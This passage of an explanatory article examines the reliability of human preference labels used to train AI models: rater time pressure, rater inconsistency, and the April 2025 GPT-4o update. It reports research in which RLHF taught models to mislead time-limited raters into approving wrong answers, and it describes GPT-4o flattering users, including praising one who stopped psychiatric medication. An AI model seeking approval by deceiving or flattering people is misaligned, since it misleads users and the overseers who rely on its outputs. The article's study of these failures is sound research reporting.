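Google told the Guardian that the suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models" and are one of many data points that together help it measure how well its systems work. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian or Fraizer, and didn't respond to The Christian Science Monitor.

If Google's description is complete, a hurried rating misinforms the company about Gemini and affects the model only if engineers act on that information. Some raters did work that sounds closer to training. Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher and one of the first 25 super raters, told Fraizer that he often rewrote AI responses or drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products. Both accounts can be true because rewriting an answer is different from rating it.

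The evidence for the skipping rule is good. TechCrunch saw the internal guidance, and Google explained the new wording without denying it. The task times depend on what raters remembered and chose to tell reporters. Their accounts also aren't fully independent, since Sawyer appears in both the Guardian and Fraizer's article, and she and Levario both supported a campaign to unionise GlobalLogic's raters. GlobalLogic fired Levario in February 2025, hours after answering his complaint about its new limits on workers' conversations.

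### The same complaints at other firms

The union behind that campaign, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), is part of the Communications Workers of America. It wants to organise these workers, so it has an interest in showing that their conditions are bad. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, it and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The two groups circulated the survey on social media and through workers' networks, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

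Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those, or somewhat over a third of everyone surveyed, felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. According to the summary, 87% were regularly given tasks for which they weren't adequately trained, but that figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed answers, about 46% said they got such tasks several times a week or more, 37% said at least once a month, and 13% said never.

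A time estimate can affect a judgement even when nobody enforces it as a deadline. In the interviews, a worker at Telus, another supplier of raters, described having five paid minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, though the video might last three hours. Any extra time was unpaid. At $14 an hour, which two Telus workers reported earning, the task pays about $1.17, so a rater who takes ten minutes to be sure earns half as much per hour as one who guesses after five. On some projects at Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, a task expired when the maximum time ran out, and the worker was paid nothing for it.

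Higher qualifications don't necessarily protect raters from this. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported in 2026 on a communications expert it calls Victoria, who evaluated a leading laboratory's model through a broker. Soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled and the marking criteria kept changing. Her paid hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks combined, and she left after just over two months. This is one anonymous account, and Bianet gives no checkable name for the broker or the laboratory.

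At the bottom of the pay range, unpaid time spent looking for work also lowers hourly earnings. TIME reports a study of 250 workers on the five platforms that AI companies most commonly used to find gig workers. They spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as searching for tasks and taking tests. They earned an average of $2.15 an hour when that time is included.

Time targets are well established in the industry. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, lists average handling time among the most widely used measures in data work. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reported similar complaints about Bard, Gemini's predecessor, from contractors at Appen and Accenture, some of whom earned as little as $14 an hour.

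### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what crowd raters notice. One group gave model outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, by their own standards. A different group marked the same outputs for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusal to answer. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors and misstatements of what the request said lowered it much less.

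Inattention doesn't explain this, because when a pair included an answer to an entirely different request, raters marked that answer down more than 97% of the time. But they also rated such answers less factual, although the instructions told them to judge truth regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their answers to the specific questions. Asking raters to score factuality on its own therefore won't fully separate truth from overall appeal.

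The researchers then varied how assertive the answers were by adding a hidden instruction to each request. They told the model to respond either cautiously and uncertainly, as if it didn't know the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well. In other versions, they asked for simple or complex language. A separate group of raters confirmed that the answers differed in tone as intended. Because the instruction might also change how many errors the model made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

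Crowd raters generally missed factual errors that the researchers caught, more often in assertive answers and less often in cautious ones. The two groups differed most sharply on cautious answers, where the crowd reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers and the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers' own judgements are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing. They also didn't compare raters who had different amounts of time. They did show that raters doing an ordinary crowd task share a tendency to favour confident answers. Assertiveness ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this figure alone doesn't prove bias. But Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than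 other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat that as preliminary evidence that preference training increases assertiveness.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the next step, training a model to win raters' approval. They used tasks with known answers so that they could compare approval with correctness. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

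Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to questions about passages. They had three minutes per question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which would take about 15 minutes to read. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests.

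These raters had a stronger incentive to be accurate than many contractors do. They earned $3 for each correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for each incorrect one, or $30 to $60 an hour at three minutes per judgement. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

The researchers trained two models for the questions, one on labels from an earlier study whose raters had no time limit and the other on public votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human labels to train a model for programs. Because their raters typically tried only two or three simple tests, they instead rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the set. This reward imitated the raters well. Its correlation with their judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between raters and actual correctness.

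RLHF made raters approve of more outputs in all three cases, while correctness barely improved:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, labels from raters without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
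| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The last column covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase.

The first two columns of figures also allow an estimate of which mistakes became more common. Approving a wrong output and rejecting a right one both add to the error rate, but the first raises approval and the second lowers it. If correctness stayed the same, half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate gives the increase in wrongly approved outputs, as a share of all outputs. For programs this is (14.4 + 14.3) / 2, or about 14 points, which is nearly all of the increase in errors. For questions with the first reward it is about 11 points out of 15.6. The remaining 5 points came from raters rejecting more correct answers, so training had made both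 the wrong and the correct answers of that model harder to judge.

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance, so a majority vote wouldn't reliably correct the errors. It would improve accuracy on the easier questions but reduce it on those that most raters got wrong.

The experiment can't establish that the three-minute limit caused the raters' errors, because no comparison group had longer. The limit was the same before and after RLHF, so the increase in errors came from the change in the model. The largest increase followed training on labels from people who'd had as much time as they wanted, so unhurried labels in training didn't guarantee a model that hurried raters could judge. The models were also small by 2024 standards, at about 7 billion parameters, and the training rewarded approval on a single type of task, whereas a commercial assistant learns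 from many signals, some of which reward correctness directly.

### How to tell a mistake from a difference of opinion

More time helps only with errors caused by rushing. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the causes of unreliable labels in Anthropic's public data. They had eight highly ranked reward models judge the same pairs. All eight disagreed with the human label in 7% of cases, and only one, two or three agreed with it in another 19%.

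The reward models aren't an independent authority on good judgement, because they learned from preference data themselves. The researchers therefore had three people look again at 160 pairs, with two options that the original raters didn't have, "both are good" and "both are bad", and explain their decisions. From these notes they identified six causes:

| Cause | Label contradicts all eight reward models and most new raters | Both answers bad | New raters disagree |
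|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Raters used different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Raters set the bar at different heights | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one pair from the first group, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original rater preferred an answer that suggested talking to the dog about what it needed over one that suggested a dog bed and toys. A second look would presumably have corrected that. But even if 64% of all labels in that group were clear mistakes, they would make up less than 5% of the dataset. Only 2% of the cases where the new raters disagreed with each other were clear mistakes. Most involved a subjective request, different criteria or different standards.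 More time wouldn't help raters with these, for example when they had to judge whether a traveller would rather go shopping or visit a zoo.

These percentages are rough because they come from a small sample and from the researchers' reading of raters' notes. They also come from 2022 conversations with models much weaker than Gemini. Mistakes might well account for a larger share when answers are longer and more technical.

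### From the experiments to a company's own labels

The experiments show that crowd raters overlook errors in confident answers, and that training for approval can increase approval while correctness stays almost the same. We can only infer that this happened to Gemini or to the model Victoria worked on, because nobody outside those companies has compared their labels with correct answers.

Raters who must judge astrophysics without knowing any have to rely on something other than the physics, and Hosking and colleagues' results suggest what that is likely to be. If so, the raters would share a bias rather than make random errors. But GlobalLogic gave some tasks to a second rater, its raters were supposed to check facts, and fifteen minutes is five times what Wen and colleagues allowed for a question. Google also says it combines the ratings with other measurements. It could measure how often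 its raters are wrong by giving them questions with known answers, and may have done so, but it has published no such figure for Gemini's raters.

### Raters who use a language model themselves

A worker paid by the task can save time by having a language model do it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an older Mechanical Turk task in which workers summarised the abstracts of research papers. They recorded keystrokes, which show whether a worker typed a summary or pasted it in, and trained a classifier to recognise model-written text. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

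A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated language model use at around 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

Both studies concern writing, so their figures can't be applied to preference labels. A choice between two answers is a single click and leaves no text for a classifier to examine. A developer paying for human judgement would therefore find it hard to catch a rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice, and other raters doing the same would agree with the result.

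### Aids to checking

Researchers have only partly tested some of the obvious remedies. Wen and colleagues' programming raters could run the code and earned up to $9 for a correct, fully confident judgement, yet their error rate still rose to 45.7%. Tools and bonuses didn't cancel the effect of training, though the raters might have done worse without them. Wen and colleagues consider judgements from several experts with no time limit the best standard, but too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, many examples and trained raters, but didn't test them.

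In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to help raters by writing critiques of code. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. However, it sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject sound code. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

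Labels can also be repaired after they are collected. Yeh and colleagues designed an automatic cleaning method around the causes they had found and used it on Anthropic's data. A model trained on the cleaned labels won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the originals. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the result shows that cleaning moved the model towards what GPT-4 prefers, but not whether people with time to check the answers would agree.

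## The same rater asked twice: PRISM and PluriHarms

A rater with plenty of time can still have no opinion. Most people asked to score a chatbot's "Hi there!" from 1 to 100 will move the slider somewhere, and that score goes into the data with all the others. Asking the same person again is one way to check whether the score reflects a real opinion.

In *Position*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for such repeats in two public datasets. They argue that developers have spent hardly any time checking whether raters had preferences, despite spending years improving how they combine them.

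### The two datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for online studies. They asked each person to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to score at every turn. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people to use their own standards.

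For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to each score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts that a user might send to a model, without any model answers. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about trafficking children across borders. The researchers wanted borderline cases, so they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from innocent to plainly harmful, and chose most of the 150 from the middle. One prompt that divided raters asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

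### Converse, Slovic and four kinds of answer

The idea that people answer questions without having opinions comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that on several issues the answers were so weakly related that many respondents seemed to have answered at random. Such answers are the non-attitudes mentioned earlier. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

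In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic made the less extreme claim that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. They may choose A over B, yet give B the higher score when they rate each separately. They may also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference can be sincere, but it may change when the question is worded differently.

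Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values and should stay fairly stable over time and across wordings, though people can care about an issue without having a settled view. The researchers sorted 44 cases from PRISM into these categories. In each case, one person had given the same model's same answer to the same message scores at least 15 points apart.

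| Category | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
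| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these cases, but that figure doesn't apply to preference labels in general. Ghafouri and colleagues picked only cases with a large gap, which left out everyone who scored a repeated answer consistently. Three scores for the same greeting also count as three pairs, so a single rater probably accounts for three of the 25.

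The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement about whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about an exchange. The researchers decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classed all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and similar set phrases as non-attitudes. Much of the strong link between subject and category therefore follows from how Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories, though they regard it as evidence for their scheme.

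Some of the gaps may come from how PRISM collected its scores. Participants scored answers alongside one another, so "Hi there!" could score higher beside a broken reply than beside a livelier one. After the opening turn, both answers came from the same model, which can easily produce the same stock reply twice. Several published examples, including a user's thank-you for some advice, clearly come from the middle of a conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the scores as given on separate occasions, but some may belong to two identical answers from the same turn. Scoring those 50 points apart would be odd, but it wouldn't show that anyone's opinion had changed over time.

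### How often raters contradicted themselves

For their broader count, Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were 15 or more points apart. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

The PluriHarms data includes only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers judged three of the seven pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. Across these three, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The share was 24.2% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 22.2% for two about finding weaknesses in an app, and 5.0% for two about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One person scored the first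 reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The average scores for the reactor prompts were 80 and 65, so the wording affected raters as a group, not just a few erratic individuals.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not everyone would agree with those decisions. One of the app prompts asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps" and doesn't rule out exploiting them. Elsewhere in the analysis, the researchers expected a prompt with a stated safety purpose to score as less harmful. A rater who scored the first app prompt as less harmful for that reason would count as inconsistent.

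The researchers expected the other four pairs to get different scores. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other what personal details it keeps about its pupils. According to the appendix, raters scored the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, just as the researchers had expected. Those cases still count among the 240 inconsistencies. Without them the total is 134, or about 20% of all pairs. (The main text defines these categories differently, but its definition would produce more than 240 inconsistencies, so the appendix must be right.)

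PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs have a similar problem. Almost all involve identical messages, but only 65 involve identical answers. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to answers that differed at least slightly.

The PRISM statistics are also hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent, that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, and that the average gap was 23.7 points. The first two figures are compatible if a few consistent raters supplied most of the pairs. The average gap is harder to explain, because the 80% of pairs with gaps below 15 can contribute at most 12 points to it. The remaining 20% would have to differ by at least about 59 points on average, but the 44 cases in the table differed by 35.

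A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold and 15-point rule but finds 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9%. That is close to the median rater's 56.4%, so the median probably comes from this larger pool, and perhaps the average gap does too. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why the pool has 64 times as many pairs. It may include different answers to the same message, since four answers make six pairs and PRISM contains tens of thousands of such pairs. A rater who gives two different answers very different scores is expressing a preference, not contradicting themselves. Until someone reconciles the two counts, neither 19.9% nor 56.4% is a safe estimate of how often PRISM's raters contradicted themselves.

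### Whether inconsistency has a direction

Non-attitudes would do limited damage if they were purely random, as the earlier arithmetic on flipped labels showed. Ghafouri and colleagues' strongest claim is therefore that inconsistency is biased in one direction. They report that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms also saw less harm.

Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured consistency across similar prompts instead. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

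But a high ratio can also come from careful reading. Suppose one rater gives 90 to each of five prompts about self-harm. Another gives 10 to a question about finding help, 90 to a request for methods, and scores in between to the other three. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater has the higher ratio and probably the lower average. The correlation between ratio and average harm score was −0.65, which may be partly because lenient raters make finer distinctions within a theme. Li and colleagues chose prompts to vary in severity, which gave raters plenty of distinctions to make.

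Removing the less consistent raters also seems to have a smaller effect than the paper's abstract suggests. The more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and Ghafouri and colleagues present this gap as the shift that filtering causes. But the overall average lies midway between two equal halves, so dropping the less consistent half raises it by only about 6.6 points.

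The paper reports that filtering raters by consistency flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted scores above 50 as votes for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. Filtering out the less consistent raters therefore flipped 11.3% of verdicts. The paper doesn't show how it arrived at 18.6%, but the researchers may have added the two results together, since 17 plus 11 is 18.7% of 150. Some borderline verdicts would also change if half the raters were dropped at random, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

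Filtering raters this way would also change whose standards count, because it would exclude more of the lenient raters. It wouldn't obviously exclude any demographic group, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predict a rater's ratio. If the lenient raters were confused, a model trained on the remaining labels might be safer, but if they had been distinguishing a worried parent's question from an abuser's, the model might learn to refuse both. Nobody has tested which would happen. Ghafouri and colleagues trained no reward model on the filtered data, and they acknowledge that the effect on a model's performance remains an open question.

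### Evidence that raters hold different values

PRISM and PluriHarms treat disagreement mainly as information about people. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found 14 participants, seven religious and seven not, who had asked a model some version of "Does God exist?", and report that people's preferences still differed when the subject was the same. Model rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Non-white Americans also tended to like a model chosen on the scores of 100 white Americans less than one chosen on the scores of a representative group of the same size.

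Some of PRISM's variation may not reflect differences in values. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on random samples of 100 people were very noisy, and they acknowledge that a slider adds noise to each person's scores. They also report that no model was the favourite of a majority in the United States, where the best one had a 45% chance of winning against three others. Differences in taste would produce a figure below 50%, but so would non-attitudes, because each of four models would win 25% of the time if people scored them at random.

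PluriHarms offers a better test, because scores with no stable basis can't help predict the same person's other scores. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, one rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it saw the average scores of all the raters instead. So people carried something stable from one prompt to the next. It may partly have been a habit of using the high or low end of the slider, but many raters can't have been answering entirely at random.

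Group membership explained much less. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But personal traits accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. A developer could therefore recruit a demographically balanced panel and still miss most of the differences between individuals.

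Neither dataset can show how much disagreement comes from different values and how much from wavering. That requires comparing how often raters agree with each other and how often they repeat their own earlier choices. If two raters agree 63% of the time but each repeats their own choice 95% of the time, their disagreement comes mostly from different views. If each repeats their own choice only 63% of the time, there is no sign of a stable difference between them. The agreement rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 compare different people, so they can't separate the two sources of disagreement either.

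### Weighting raters or keeping several answers

Methods from 2026 take opposite approaches to disagreement. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each pair of answers has one true preference that nobody observes directly. The method estimates which answer is probably better, given how reliable each rater seems, then uses those results to update its estimate of each rater's reliability. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle, and discards pairs that come out as ties.

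Training then gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable raters agree. If five raters are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote gets a consensus score of 1 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.03. The training weight calculated from this score is never below one half, so even an evenly split pair counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. The researchers report better results than with standard training.

"Reliable" here means that a rater tends to match the preference inferred from everybody's votes. Someone with an unusual but stable view would get a low score, even though they would pass a test based on repeated questions. Each pair that stays in the training data has one winner, and choosing the other answer makes a rater count as less reliable, although Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to impose one objectively correct answer.

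In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) want to keep every answer that people find acceptable. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence. Both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, can be reasonable answers. They had 20 Malaysian participants judge three answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people saw each prompt and could accept any number of its answers. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority approval, meaning that two or more of the three people accepted them. One set of answers came top for only 14 prompts but had majority approval for 73.

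Picking a single winner throws away answers that people accept. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and accepting that share at random would still have given about 80% of prompts two or more answers with majority approval, so the 79% isn't evidence that they had considered views. Their written reasons are better evidence, since Chua and colleagues found that these often reflected coherent local or practical concerns. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so how a model would learn from a set of acceptable answers remains untested.

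### Adding repeats to ordinary labelling

Checking whether raters agree with themselves needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the first answer. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000.

Such repeats would also give a rough estimate of how many choices are non-attitudes. If a rater has a settled preference on a share s of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, they will repeat their earlier choice with probability s + (1 − s)/2. A rater who matches 80% of the time therefore has a settled preference on 60% of pairs. Estimates for individual raters are imprecise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but a rater who matches on 16 out of 20 could have a true match rate from about 58%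 to 92%. This makes repeats more useful for judging a whole pool than for deciding which raters to dismiss.

A developer also has to vary the wording to detect constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues propose writing equivalent versions of 10–15% of items, though their own app prompts show that it is hard to write two versions everyone considers equivalent. They also recommend an "unsure" option for people without an opinion.

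### Consistent raters who mean different things by "helpful"

None of these checks will catch raters who understand the question differently. Suppose a user writes that her father has just been diagnosed with dementia. One answer lists local services and legal steps, and the other offers sympathy and asks how she is coping. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean practical chooses the first, and one who takes it to mean supportive chooses the second. If asked again a month later, both may make the same choice, which would make their labels reliable even though the two raters are measuring different things.

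The two raters might even agree on which answer was more practical and which was kinder. But in the preference data, their different choices look the same as a clash of values, and a developer who built a separate reward model for each rater would be solving the wrong problem. Ghafouri and colleagues say the developer should instead fix the question, for example by asking about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately.

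"Harmful" is just as ambiguous. A prompt about the objects people use to injure themselves could get a low score from a rater who judges the user's likely intentions and a high score from one who considers what someone could do with the answer. PluriHarms let raters interpret the scale by their own values. In a small follow-up survey, Ghafouri and colleagues instead asked whether an accurate and helpful response would be harmful in the real world, which directs raters' attention to the answer.

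To find out what raters mean, researchers can interview them about how they decided. They can also test whether people from different groups who otherwise judge alike diverge on particular items, which psychologists call differential item functioning. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters for important datasets. They estimate that a full programme, including retests after a week or two, would add at least 50% to the cost of collecting the labels.

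## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval against testers' doubts

ChatGPT's users rate answers by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without being told what "helpful" means. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on these ratings. The users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's own testers felt that something was off. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update in April 2025, but withdrew it within days because the model had become markedly more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy.

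### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their psychiatric medication.

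Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 29 April, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a second, much fuller explanation on 2 May.

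### How the update passed review

Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Results also looked good in live comparisons (A/B tests), in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and how they used ChatGPT.

The third source of evidence was a group of experienced employees who spend time talking to each new model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process didn't test for it. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' vague doubts, and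 they launched the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether it had improved. Users who enjoy flattery will probably also choose a flattering model in side-by-side comparisons and use it more, so those measures may not have provided an independent check.

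### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

A week after the release, OpenAI suspected that the changes had together made the model sycophantic by weakening a primary reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. It thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

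One could test the suspicion about the clicks by training the same update without them and comparing the two models. OpenAI reported no such experiment in either post, and it did not disclose how much weight the clicks had in the reward.

### How a slight lean grows in training

A thumbs-up shows that one user was pleased enough to click at that moment. Users who never click leave no record, and they may have different tastes. A user who clicks has usually seen only one answer, so the click can't show whether another would have been better. That user knows what they wanted, which a contract rater has to guess, but is also the person the model is flattering. Users also click before they see the consequences of an answer. Someone told that their plan to quit a job is brave may click thumbs-up that evening, and the click will still count as a success if the plan goes badly three months later.

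OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Even a useful signal can do harm at a small weight if it leans the wrong way on some requests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out why. They start from the usual aim of RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. With only one flattering and one honest answer to choose from, this gives

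odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(β × g), where g = reward for flattery − reward for honesty

The sign of g determines which way the model moves, and β determines how far. Suppose a model flatters 10% of the time before training, and the main reward scores the honest answer 0.2 points higher than the flattering one. A reward based on clicks scores the flattering answer 3 points higher, and the developer adds one tenth of it to the main reward. The gap g then changes from −0.2 to −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1.

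| Training pressure β | Flattery with the main reward only | Flattery with a tenth of the click reward added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 45% |
| 40 | under 0.01% | 86% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how training can turn a slight preference among raters into a model that flatters most of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that raters choose the flattering answer 52.5% of the time.

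Real models choose among a vast number of answers, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering ones with extremely high rewards can dominate when training optimizes strongly for reward, even if honest answers score higher on average. They also show that if a model almost never agrees with false claims beforehand, training has hardly any flattery to amplify. Finally, they derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy.

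In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) observed such growth in a small language model. They trained it on scores from an AI judge that followed rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. For each of 20 values, one rubric emphasised the value and another favoured its opposite. A language model wrote the rubrics from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy, yet the rubric emphasising supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views".

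The researchers then measured inappropriate agreement, where the model goes along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. The gap between the two kinds of rubric was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. They had picked values that were likely to produce the effect, and with 20 random values the gaps went in both directions. Still, a developer can't assume that replacing users' clicks with an AI judge will remove the problem.

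### Earlier evidence from Anthropic's preference data

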